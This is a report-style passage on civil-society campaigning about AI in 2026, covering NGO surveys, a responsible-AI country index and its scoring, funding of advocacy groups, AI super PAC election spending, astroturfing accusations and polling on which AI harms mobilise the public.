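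The campaign against Palantir became more urgent during the 2026 war on Iran, when a strike killed more than 100 children at a primary school in Minab. The network seems to hold Palantir and the US government responsible. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Without the Pentagon's findings, campaigners can't show how much the software contributed to the strike, which is the accountability problem they have been warning about.

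### Expertise without crowds

A few specialists did much of the work of the European coalition, which gathered 150 signatures. Its 2024 verdict on the AI Act lists eleven contributors from nine organisations. Seven of those organisations were among the nine that wrote the detailed analysis of the Omnibus two years later. If two or three of these groups lost their grants, Europe could lose much of its capacity to read a draft law closely, even though the number of potential signatories would hardly change.

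The Reclaim Your Face coalition struggled to mobilise public support. Its official petition to make the Commission consider a ban on biometric mass surveillance needed a million signatures but collected fewer than 100,000. Lawmakers still adopted a partial ban, so a few people in Brussels who could propose exact wording achieved more than the petition did. ECNL (2024) credits years of such advocacy for the ban.

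Expertise was less useful once governments had made up their minds. Ministers were unlikely to lose an election over the database entry for a border system, whereas councillors in Virginia lost their seats over a data centre. Volunteer groups that can draw large crowds might put more electoral pressure on ministers, although a protest with a general demand can't specify which exemption to delete. Some of these groups have begun to take an interest, and Pull The Plug has put up posters about AI in warfare at OpenAI's London office.

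The campaign against SyRI combined local organising with litigation, drawing on residents' experience of living in a district under suspicion and lawyers' knowledge of human-rights law. The trade union FNV organised meetings with residents of the Rotterdam neighbourhoods where the software was in use. The city stopped using it there in 2019, months before lawyers won the national case.

That combination is difficult in countries with fewer specialists and less freedom. A Nigerian respondent told CIVICUS that the country lacks experts who could test a face-recognition system for bias, so campaigners can't credibly challenge the people using it. An organisation in Afghanistan said it avoids campaigning on AI because it is dangerous. Global meetings don't make up for this, since visas and travel are expensive and much of the discussion is in English.

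## Surveys of organisations and an index of 135 countries

CIVICUS surveyed its members for a 2026 report, and nearly half of the civil-society organisations that replied were doing nothing to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to, and only 17 per cent were already trying.

Far more of the surveyed organisations used AI than campaigned on it. Namuyanja notes in *Building Policies and Practices That Enable Responsible AI Use in Civil Society* that only 63 of the 293 respondents had not adopted it. The other 230 mostly used it for a few tasks such as research, while the 17 per cent that campaigned on it come to about 50 organisations. Something other than inexperience with AI was therefore keeping most respondents from campaigning.

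The survey can't show which regions have the least campaigning, because CIVICUS sent it only to its own members and doesn't break down the replies by region in its description of the methods. Members of an international alliance probably have better contacts than the average local association, and those interested in AI had more reason to reply. Both biases would make the 17 per cent figure too high for civil society as a whole. The survey probably also missed many of the newer campaigners, since volunteers who want a pause in AI development and neighbours fighting a data centre have little reason to join CIVICUS.

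### The Globethics survey

Globethics, an ethics non-profit based in Geneva, ran a smaller survey in June 2025. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) reports answers from 85 organisations. Most were in Africa, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean, then South and Southeast Asia. Of these organisations, 51 per cent had taken part in AI governance during the previous three years, three times the share of CIVICUS's respondents that campaign.

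Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Globethics included universities in civil society and counted joint research as participation, and 42 organisations had done such research. Only 21 had run awareness or advocacy campaigns, 16 had joined government consultations and five had gone to court. The 21 that had campaigned make up 25 per cent of the sample, much closer to CIVICUS's figure.

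The survey also asked which subjects the organisations worked on.

| Subject | Organisations, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Education | 59 |
| Privacy and data protection | 31 |
| AI governance and regulation | 30 |
| AI safety and security | 26 |
| Unequal access to technology | 19 |
| Human rights | 18 |
| Gender, biased algorithms, existential risk, jobs | 18 or fewer each |

Globethics found its respondents through its own networks, and higher education is one of its main fields, so education's large lead may partly reflect whom it asked. The list had no separate entry for weapons or data centres, so an organisation working on either would have had to choose a broader heading. At most about a fifth of the sample worked on existential risk, which is still more than one might expect given that the pause marches all took place in Britain, the United States or Germany.

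Language also affected the results. When Globethics asked organisations what would most strengthen civil society's role, 50 chose technical training, 46 chose more funding, and only one chose translating policy documents into local languages. Globethics worked mainly in English, so the organisations that most needed translations were the least likely to answer.

### What stops organisations from campaigning

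Both surveys asked about obstacles, though in different ways, so the percentages below give only a rough order.

| Obstacle | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | 60% | Globethics |
| Too little technical expertise | 49% | Globethics |
| Governments and companies don't disclose when and how they use AI | 45% | CIVICUS |
| Too few staff | 42% | Globethics |
| Developers don't explain how their systems work | 38% | CIVICUS |

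CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* also gives lack of money and expertise as the main reasons groups in the Global South stay out of AI campaigning. The two shortages make each other worse. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it lacked expertise in AI policy and couldn't afford to attend the conferences where it might gain some and meet policymakers.

Secrecy is an obstacle that training and grants don't remove. A Tanzanian respondent said that neither the government nor companies reveal when, where or how they use AI, so nobody can check whether they are breaking human-rights standards.

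Disha Verma, of the Tech Global Institute, told CIVICUS that in India plenty of money is available for work on guardrails or for helping the government write rules. Funders lose interest, she said, when researchers ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all. India's AI programme is also a source of national pride, so critics risk seeming unpatriotic.

Verma doubts that regulation would solve the problem either. She considers India's government authoritarian and expects it to use any new powers over AI for surveillance and censorship, but she also thinks unregulated companies would be dangerous. PauseAI's plan for a treaty depends on trusting governments to enforce it. An Indian campaigner who agreed with PauseAI about the danger could reasonably hesitate to ask for a treaty.

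### How the Global Index scores civil society

The Global Index on Responsible AI tries to compare countries, which neither survey can do. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes it. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), one local researcher in each of 135 countries looked for public evidence dating from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. They could use sources in any national language, and several layers of reviewers checked their work. The researchers recorded 615 civil-society initiatives and 828 government ones.

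Government policies and their implementation count for 60 per cent of a country's overall score, general conditions such as the rule of law for 30 per cent, and civil society for 10 per cent. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight partly because the evidence on it varies so much between countries.

They score civil-society engagement separately in four areas, each with its own list of topics.

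| Area | Topics |
|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | Gender, children, culture and language, disability |
| Ethics and sustainability | Fairness, transparency, human oversight, environmental impact |
| Labour and skills | Labour protections, retraining, AI literacy |
| Trust and safety | Safety and security, remedies, impact assessments, misinformation and violence, data protection, data sharing, consumer protection |

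A researcher could enter up to six initiatives in each area, one for each of six types. The score then takes two steps:

initiative's contribution = topics it addresses ÷ topics in the area

engagement score = average contribution × adjustment

The adjustment is 0.25 for a country with one initiative, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 1 for four or more.

Take an invented country with four initiatives in ethics and sustainability, each of which addresses three of the four topics. Each contributes 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the average is 0.75. Four initiatives earn the full adjustment, and the score stays at 0.75. The index then rescales the result so that the highest score any country achieved, 0.8125, becomes 100. The invented country gets 0.75 ÷ 0.8125, or 92 out of 100. (One printed equation multiplies by 81 instead, which would cap the scale at about 66 and looks like a slip.)

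Suppose residents start a fifth campaign, against the water use of data centres. It addresses only environmental impact, so it contributes 0.25. The average falls to 0.65, and the country's score drops from 92 to 80.

| Initiatives in the invented country | Average contribution | Adjustment | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, addressing all four topics | 1 | 0.25 | 31 |
| Four, each addressing three topics | 0.75 | 1 | 92 |
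| The same four, plus one on environmental impact | 0.65 | 1 | 80 |

The country has more campaigning than before but a lower score. The formula gives higher scores for covering more topics, so a general conference on responsible AI can score higher than a lawsuit that stops one harmful system. A single-issue campaign contributes only 0.14 in trust and safety, which has seven topics, compared with 0.33 in labour and skills, which has three. A country whose groups all specialise would therefore seem much less active on safety than on labour, even with the same number of groups in each.

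The limit of six, by contrast, hides large movements, because a country with six active organisations could get the same score as one with hundreds. Data Center Watch had counted 188 American groups opposing data centres by mid-2025, but the US researcher could enter at most six initiatives for the whole of ethics and sustainability.

The index also counts more than campaigning as engagement. Retraining and AI literacy are two of the three topics under labour and skills, so it counts both charities that teach people to use chatbots and unions that strike over them. The evidence stops in September 2025, so the scores leave out nearly everything that American residents, New York's nurses and London's marchers did in 2026.

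### Where the index finds gaps

The 615 initiatives average between four and five per country, out of a possible 24, so the researcher in an average country found about one civil-society initiative in each area. Some researchers may have missed small groups, especially those that organise by phone or at meetings and publish nothing, but the figure is still low for a search that lasted through much of the AI boom.

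The overall rankings are a poor guide to where those initiatives are, because a country that went from no engagement to the maximum in all four areas would gain only 8 points out of 100. Global Center on AI Governance's *The Outsized Role of African Civil Society and Universities* draws on the index's 2024 edition, which found groups working on responsible AI in 30 African countries and singled out South Africa, Tunisia, Benin and Morocco for their active civil society. In the 2026 ranking, South Africa is 77th and Tunisia 110th. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one also counted universities and companies, but a country can have an active civil society without a well-prepared government.

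According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the 2026 edition finds that groups across Africa mostly raise awareness, train people and build partnerships. Fewer try to hold governments or companies to account. The Globethics survey, most of whose respondents were African, found a similar pattern, with 59 organisations working on education and only five that had gone to court.

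Raising awareness is a sensible first step where few people know what AI is. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a survey of 3,095 South Africans in which about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of the term. African campaigners also have few rules to enforce. The index records 170 cases in which an African government had a policy on one of its topics, and only 21 per cent of those policies were legally binding. A group that wants to sue over a biased system may therefore have no law to rely on, even if its country has a strategy on fairness in AI.

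Accountability work is already needed, since the index documents government use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk to rights in 35 countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Those three may not be the worst cases in Africa, because the researchers relied on public reports, which Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge are scarcer where civil society is weak.

Governments also give campaigners few ways to take part. Only 36 of the 135 countries (27 per cent) have a working mechanism for including civil-society organisations in AI governance. A national AI policy exists in 73, so at least half of the governments with a policy have no such mechanism. This part of the index measures what governments offer, not what campaigners do, so it could credit a ministry for an advisory council of friendly charities and miss protests by campaigners who have no seat on one.

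The index has no information on about a third of the world's countries, because it includes only those where a suitable researcher was found. Russia and Iran are missing, but so is Sweden, which suggests that repression isn't the only reason. In Oceania, the index covers only Australia and New Zealand, and Globethics didn't cover the region systematically, so neither source can show whether anyone in the Pacific islands campaigns on AI. The index covers the Middle East better than Globethics does, which didn't include it among its main regions.

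### Summits and the first UN dialogue

Some decisions that affect these countries are made elsewhere, and their governments often take no part in them either. Gálvez Callirgos cites a UN count of which countries joined seven international AI initiatives between 2019 and 2024, including the principles adopted by the G20 and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
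|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The count slightly exaggerates the exclusion, because some of the seven were not open to every country. For example, only G7 members could sign the G7 statement. But a campaigner in one of the 118 absent countries couldn't influence these texts by lobbying her own government, and would have had to reach the meetings herself.

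Funding and visa problems make that difficult. CIVICUS's respondents also describe obstacles they face even after they are invited. A Nigerian organisation said that companies tend to dominate discussions. A Jordanian organisation wants to represent Arab civil society but struggles with language as well as travel. Joining online would avoid the need for a visa, but many meetings don't allow it, and an organisation in South Sudan said that poor internet connections keep groups there out of policy discussions.

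In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Partnership on AI (2026) describes it as a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. CIVICUS's evidence on travel costs and visas dates from the spring, before the meeting, so it can't show how many groups from the Global South attended. An attendance list by country would be much better evidence.

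Some organisers have tried to lower the cost of attending. The MAP-AI project paid for four dozen academics and civil-society experts from the Global South to travel to India's AI summit in February 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative, which runs the project with a law university in Delhi. This helped those who went, but it amounts to fewer than one person for each of the 118 absent countries. The project later gathered 80 endorsements from organisations and individuals for *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, an open letter it published in October. People can sign a letter without getting a visa, but signing doesn't give them a chance to negotiate the wording of a treaty.

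Citizens' Track on AI wants to bring ordinary people as well as organisations into the UN process. It proposes community assemblies whose conclusions would feed into international talks, and in July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. The assemblies could reach people whom no charity represents, but each would need a government or local organisation willing to host it, and hosts are hardest to find in the countries with the fewest campaigners.

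UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran a more open global consultation while drafting its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It held 11 regional and subregional meetings online and received more than 50,000 comments from over 600 participants. African participants asked for safeguards against surveillance, and Latin Americans stressed accountability and Indigenous perspectives. All 193 member states adopted the text, but it isn't binding, which probably made governments more relaxed about who contributed.

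Organisations that take part in AI governance don't necessarily influence it. Globethics asked organisations that had been involved to rate their own influence from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.2. When respondents ranked the actors in global AI governance, they put civil society last, well behind large technology companies and regulators in rich countries. These two results are somewhat at odds, perhaps because organisations judge themselves more generously than they judge civil society as a whole. Respondents gave current arrangements 2.76 out of 5 for representing their region's interests.

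CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* recommends that coalitions on AI governance include more groups from the Global South, along with unions, artists, and environmental and anti-racist movements. Those are mostly the people who have campaigned separately in richer countries. A wider coalition would have more political influence at a UN meeting, but its members would have to agree on what to ask for. Nearly 40 of Globethics's 85 respondents already named poor coordination as a weakness.

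### China and other closed civic spaces

Civic space is people's freedom to organise, speak and protest. CIVICUS rates it in five categories, from open to closed. In 2025, only 7.2 per cent of the world's population lived in countries in the top two categories, about half the share of a year earlier. Groups still campaign in some countries with lower ratings, including Brazil and India, where digital-rights groups track face recognition and take governments or companies to court.

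China, which CIVICUS puts in the lowest category, is much harder to assess. It has some of the world's leading AI companies and very extensive state surveillance, so campaigners should have plenty to work on. But the law allows no independent trade unions, and organisations need official approval to operate. A count of registered groups or public protests would find few that criticise the state's use of AI, whether people were content with it or afraid to object.

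The index ranks China 42nd. Adeleke and colleagues also tested other reasonable ways of combining the same data, which ranked China between 40th and 72nd. A country with many AI rules but little independent campaigning would show this kind of spread, because the index gives policy six times the weight of civil society. Low scores for the rule of law or access to information would have a similar effect.

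Some people in China have objected to AI despite the risks of doing so. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a law professor who sued after the park told season-ticket holders to enter by face scan. The next year, police in Beijing detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised food-delivery riders, whose deadlines depend on the platforms' algorithms. Although two cases can't show how common such concerns are, they suggest that one person may be able to challenge a company, while organising workers is much more dangerous. If so, concern about AI in China will mostly appear as individual complaints, which surveys of organisations miss.

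The Afghan organisation that avoids campaigning on AI because of the danger also told CIVICUS that it understood what AI could mean for human rights and hoped to do more "once a safer environment becomes available". It would look the same in a table of campaigns as an organisation that had never thought about AI. Many others in its position presumably didn't answer the survey, since even admitting an interest in criticising the government can be risky.

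Less severe restrictions can also change what organisations work on. CIPESA, the African digital-rights group that published Namuyanja's article, describes laws across the continent that impose heavy registration requirements and fees and restrict foreign funding and advocacy. It supports a request for the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights to say how far such laws may go. An anonymous respondent told CIVICUS that groups fear losing their registration if they criticise government surveillance or policing systems. Teaching AI literacy is much safer for such groups than campaigning against a police contract, which may be another reason African organisations do more teaching than accountability work.

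## Funding records and the campaigns they favour

Funding explains some, but not most, of the differences between AI campaigns. Lawsuits, legal analysis and lobbying need paid specialists, so the harms campaigners fight in those ways get attention partly because foundations pay for the work. People living near planned data centres can organise for much less money, and they have formed hundreds of groups without comparable grant funding. US election money is far larger than most grants to campaigners, and much of it comes from people who run or invest in AI companies.

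### Budgets on one scale

The table converts each sum to dollars a year, at $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Group or funder | Sum and period | Dollars a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | About $600,000 since 2023 | About 200,000 | Organising |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | 130,000 | Organising and lobbying |
| European AI & Society Fund, average grant | About €129,000 over two years | 74,000 | Advocacy, lawsuits, research |
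| The same fund, all 14 grants | €1.8 million over two years | 1 million | The same |
| Open Philanthropy, one call for proposals | About $40 million in 2025 | 40 million, once | Technical AI-safety research |
| Humanity AI, a group of US foundations | $500 million over five years from 2025 | 100 million | Public-interest work on AI |

The last two rows show pledges, which may differ from what funders have paid. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI-safety work. The money in its 2025 call for research proposals alone could have funded PauseAI for 200 years, which supports Gates's complaint that grassroots groups get little compared with the rest of the field. The Future of Life Institute is an exception among organisations that want to stop superintelligence, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then valued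 at about $665 million.

The two PauseAI rows overlap because the global body paid all of the British branch's costs until the middle of 2026, when it asked national branches to raise their own money. By June the British branch had collected about £5,000 from individuals, enough to cover less than three weeks of its costs. Five months later it led the largest pause march to date, so it must have found more money.

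### What a European grant buys

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 14 foundations and has supported more than 60 organisations in 27 countries since 2020. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes its latest renewals, some of which appear below.

| Recipient | Grant over two years | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| ICCL Enforce, Ireland | €200,000 | Pressing regulators to enforce the AI Act; investigating AI in public bodies |
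| Algorithm Audit, Netherlands | €179,400 | Testing chatbots that governments use to inform citizens |
| Foxglove, Britain and elsewhere | €160,000 | Challenging data centres and Google's AI summaries of news; supporting content moderators |
| European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance | €120,000 | Studying how sex workers use AI; training them to protect their rights online |
| Civio, Spain | €77,000 | Journalism and lawsuits about secret public algorithms |

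Civio had already won a Supreme Court case over software that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and the grant will help it apply the ruling to other systems. This sort of work is slow and technical, and few volunteers could do it in their spare time.

Most of the 13 grants the fund describes concern discrimination, surveillance or automated decisions by public bodies. Three also cover the environmental harms of AI. The fund does not mention extinction or autonomous weapons in any of its descriptions. Its choices therefore partly explain why Europe has so many professional campaigners on rights, though several recipients are older than the fund and would probably have campaigned on AI without it.

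The fund considered renewal proposals from 24 organisations and ended its support for ten, which may provide a better test of how much the money matters. If those ten stop working on AI over the next two years while the others continue, that would suggest that this kind of campaigning depends on grants. The comparison would be imperfect because the fund presumably kept the groups it thought strongest.

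The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* calls the field under-resourced and says far more organisations want to do this work than the fund can support. The fund has a reason to stress the shortage because it wants other foundations to contribute, but it also turned away ten of its own grantees, which suggests that the shortage is real.

### Guardrails or refusal

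Disha Verma says funders back guardrails but not arguments for keeping AI out of policing or welfare. If that is right, money also influences what campaigners ask for. CIVICUS says funding from the technology industry is especially likely to exclude critical work.

One grant from Google's charitable arm fits the first half of her claim. It paid for *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make AI rules in different places compatible. The study describes existing AI governance frameworks as "largely guardrails". Two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. Compatible rules would save money for any company that sells AI in many countries. They might also be good rules, and Faveri and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. But a charity arguing that a police force should buy no AI would have little to offer such a funder.

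Some European grants do support refusal of AI. A €120,000 grant will help EDRi "contest the unchecked growth of AI systems" and co-lead Protect Not Surveil, a coalition against the use of AI in policing and migration. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, has a €118,500 grant to create the country's first public register of AI used by national authorities and EU agencies, with a focus on borders and police.

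Even these grants fund work that would allow AI in some public services. EDRi accepts uses that are "genuinely necessary and proportionate", and Foxglove plans to challenge governments that introduce AI "without safeguards", which is close to a guardrail argument. Verma was also talking about India, where a European foundation's grants may not help. Testing her claim there would require comparing the applications that funders rejected with those they accepted.

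### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and two networks dominated that spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
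|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation; one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Raised by its parent non-profit | No parent non-profit | More than $80 million by June, by its own account |
| Spent on candidates by July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

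Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, shows that four people supplied 93 per cent of the first network's money. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture-capital firm, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

Public First's donors are harder to identify because its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name them. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million by then, which leaves about $60 million from other sources. Public First Action's organisers attribute the surge in donations to a backlash against industry spending.

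By July, Public First Action's super PACs had spent more than twice the $9.2 million they had reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Later filings may account for some of the difference. Anthropic's gift officially can't, because *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred Public First Action from using the money on elections. That restriction has limited force, though, since a non-profit that uses Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

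Public First is therefore a doubtful example of civil society, even though it asks for some of the same laws as charities. Some critics say the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business. A small campaign that wants stricter rules could find Public First a useful ally on one bill but uninterested in, say, pausing Anthropic's research.

### What the election money achieved

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to oppose or support one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent more than that in his favour.

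Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated a candidate it wanted to punish but had not elected an opponent of regulation, and Public First had lost the race despite outspending Leading the Future. Fortune (2026) found that by late June AI companies had gained very little from spending in 35 elections. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

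Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge calculates that, by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The rest of their general-election money mostly went to candidates almost certain to win. Donors can hope for gratitude from these candidates, and the network can cite a high success rate. However, these wins don't show whether the money won votes.

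Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which was more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who lost his seat.

Neither result is strong evidence about AI, because Democrats did well in many states that night. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio race.

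AI money also reached voters through partisan campaigns. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to a Democratic and a Republican arm in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who liked either advert could easily have missed that its sponsor wanted weaker AI rules.

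Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, by Stan's count. Local campaigners didn't need to match the super PACs' budgets in these votes, which were about data centres rather than candidates.

### The charge that AI protest is manufactured

Some conservative writers think wealthy donors are behind the protests too. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, says this about a September march on OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, claims that conservative opposition to AI and data centres has secret left-wing backers.

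Astroturfing means that a hidden sponsor pays for a campaign and directs it while pretending it is spontaneous. Parts of this charge against pause groups are reasonable. They have paid staff who plan marches and train volunteers to speak to politicians, and a few rich donors support much of the wider AI-safety field, so an outsider might well ask who pays for the campaign materials. But most established campaigns have staff and buy props, so these facts alone don't show astroturfing.

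PauseAI's finances don't look like those of a group with a secret sponsor. It asks for money in public, and its British branch shows prospective donors a breakdown of its costs. The branch also couldn't have afforded to hire a crowd, since paying each of November's 1,000 marchers £100 would have used up its whole annual budget. A published budget doesn't identify every donor, so it can't rule out a secret sponsor, but the accusers would need evidence of a payment or an instruction from one.

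PauseAI's organisers describe their members as people with busy lives who volunteer because they fear for their children. This is the organisers' own response to an accusation, and it applies only to PauseAI. Stop the AI Race is a separate campaign, and establishing who paid for its marches would require its own records.

The number of opponents is harder to explain with Curtis's theory. A secret network could pay for a website or an organiser, and perhaps for a group that claims to speak for conservatives, but it would struggle to create 843 local groups and persuade Republican officials across the country to risk their seats.

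Campaigners make a similar accusation against the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 people with followings on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured AI companies. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". The evidence is partly circumstantial, and the publisher, The Midas Project, is a campaign group.

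However, one of the posts was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future. Build American AI organises what it presents as grassroots support for the industry and doesn't have to reveal its donors. That is closer to astroturfing than anything in PauseAI's published finances, though one labelled advert doesn't show who paid for the other posts.

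Even the industry's disclosed money can be hard to follow, because the public can see who gave most of it but not always who received it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC's network had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

### Work that costs no funder anything

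The most obvious gap in grant records is volunteer time. One founder of PauseAI Australia, an IT worker, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and another is a maths teacher. Neither would appear in a list of grants, and their work may matter more in a country with few professional lobbyists on AI.

Before interest surged in September, volunteers gave PauseAI UK a modest amount of time. Its 20 or so most active volunteers each gave more than three hours a month, or at least 720 hours a year between them. At an assumed £15 an hour, that is worth about £11,000, roughly a tenth of the branch's budget. The true figure is higher, because some volunteers gave much more than the minimum and many others came to marches. But the branch still depended more on paid staff than one might expect of a group described as grassroots.

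Unions barely appear in grant records because their members fund them through dues. The records also leave out the wages that strikers give up. If each of the 15,000 New York nurses who went on strike lost $8,000, which is a guess, the total was $120 million, more than AI super PACs spent on the whole election. AI was only one of the nurses' grievances, so most of that sum belongs to other causes, but even a tenth of it would be several times the European fund's €1.8 million.

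Families suing chatbot companies may not need a grant either, since American injury lawyers often take a share of any settlement instead of charging a fee. That arrangement works best when the client has suffered a serious injury and the defendant is rich. It helps much less when someone wants to know why a government algorithm stopped a small benefit payment, which is one reason foundations matter more to such campaigns.

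Grant records can also be misleading about which countries receive help. Foxglove's European grant covers support for content moderators, and the organisation lists Kenya, Ghana, Brazil and South Africa among the places where it works. A search for grants to Kenyan groups would miss any money Foxglove spends there and make the country's data workers look even more isolated than they are.

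## Polls and experiments on what moves people

Campaigners have to decide which harm to talk about first and how disruptive to be, and researchers have tested both choices. In one British experiment, people were most willing to act against AI's environmental harms and least willing to act against human extinction, which is PauseAI's main subject. Other experiments suggest that extreme protests reduce support for a movement, although they may help its more moderate groups.

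### The Social Change Lab experiment

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to know why many people worry about AI but few campaign on it. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to present people with different harms, including job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and then see whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

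The March 2026 experiment involved 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes it as a randomised trial and gives some of the scores for how willing people were to act after reading about a harm.

| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 (highest) |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
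| Human extinction | 14 (lowest) |

A score of 100 can't mean that everyone was ready to act, so the Lab presumably gave the top harm 100 and scaled the others relative to it. The scores rank the harms but don't show how many more people would act on one than on another.

Other accounts of the Lab's research from about the same time emphasise weapons. Transformer reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network wrote that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was "therefore" the most likely to prompt protest. The finding about concern may well be right, but the conclusion about protest doesn't follow from it, and environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act. A person can fear autonomous weapons without knowing what to do about them, whereas opponents of a planned data centre know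 where it would be built and can lobby the council before it votes.

The ranking may also change with the news. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week the Grok scandal peaked. That timing suggests many people took part before the war on Iran began in late February, so the results may understate how many would now act against military AI.

By the end of the survey, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise to protest, but signing was easy for people already answering a survey about AI. A quarter of British adults would be roughly 14 million people, whereas the largest march for a pause in AI development drew about 1,000.

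*Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by the Lab, tested five arguments for protest rights on 3,493 British adults. All five improved attitudes, but only one, which gave examples of protests that had worked, led more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP. It raised the share who clicked by two percentage points, but had the smallest effect on attitudes. In the same research, 73 per cent of people thought protest rarely or never made a difference. The trial was not about AI, but it suggests that a campaign could improve attitudes without getting many more people to act.

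### Which harms worry people most

Surveys that ask people how worried they are produce a different ranking. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a US study of 16 concerns, run by Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the others. More than half of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 per cent worried more about themselves than about society. Conservatives and progressives had similar overall levels of concern.

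*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The Lab's experiment also put extinction at the bottom, but jobs got only a middling score there. A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries ranked job losses second among people's concerns, behind AI replacing human relationships. Many people seem to worry about their jobs without seeing how a campaign could protect them.

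Polls about a single harm usually find large majorities, but they can't show which harm matters most to people. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 76 per cent of Americans are concerned about government surveillance with AI and 75 per cent want meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. The poll comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such limits. Opinion on weapons also depends on what other countries do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but views shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore have to persuade people that rivals would keep to it.

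The table compares these findings with where grassroots groups are active.

| Harm group | Evidence of public feeling | Grassroots campaigning |
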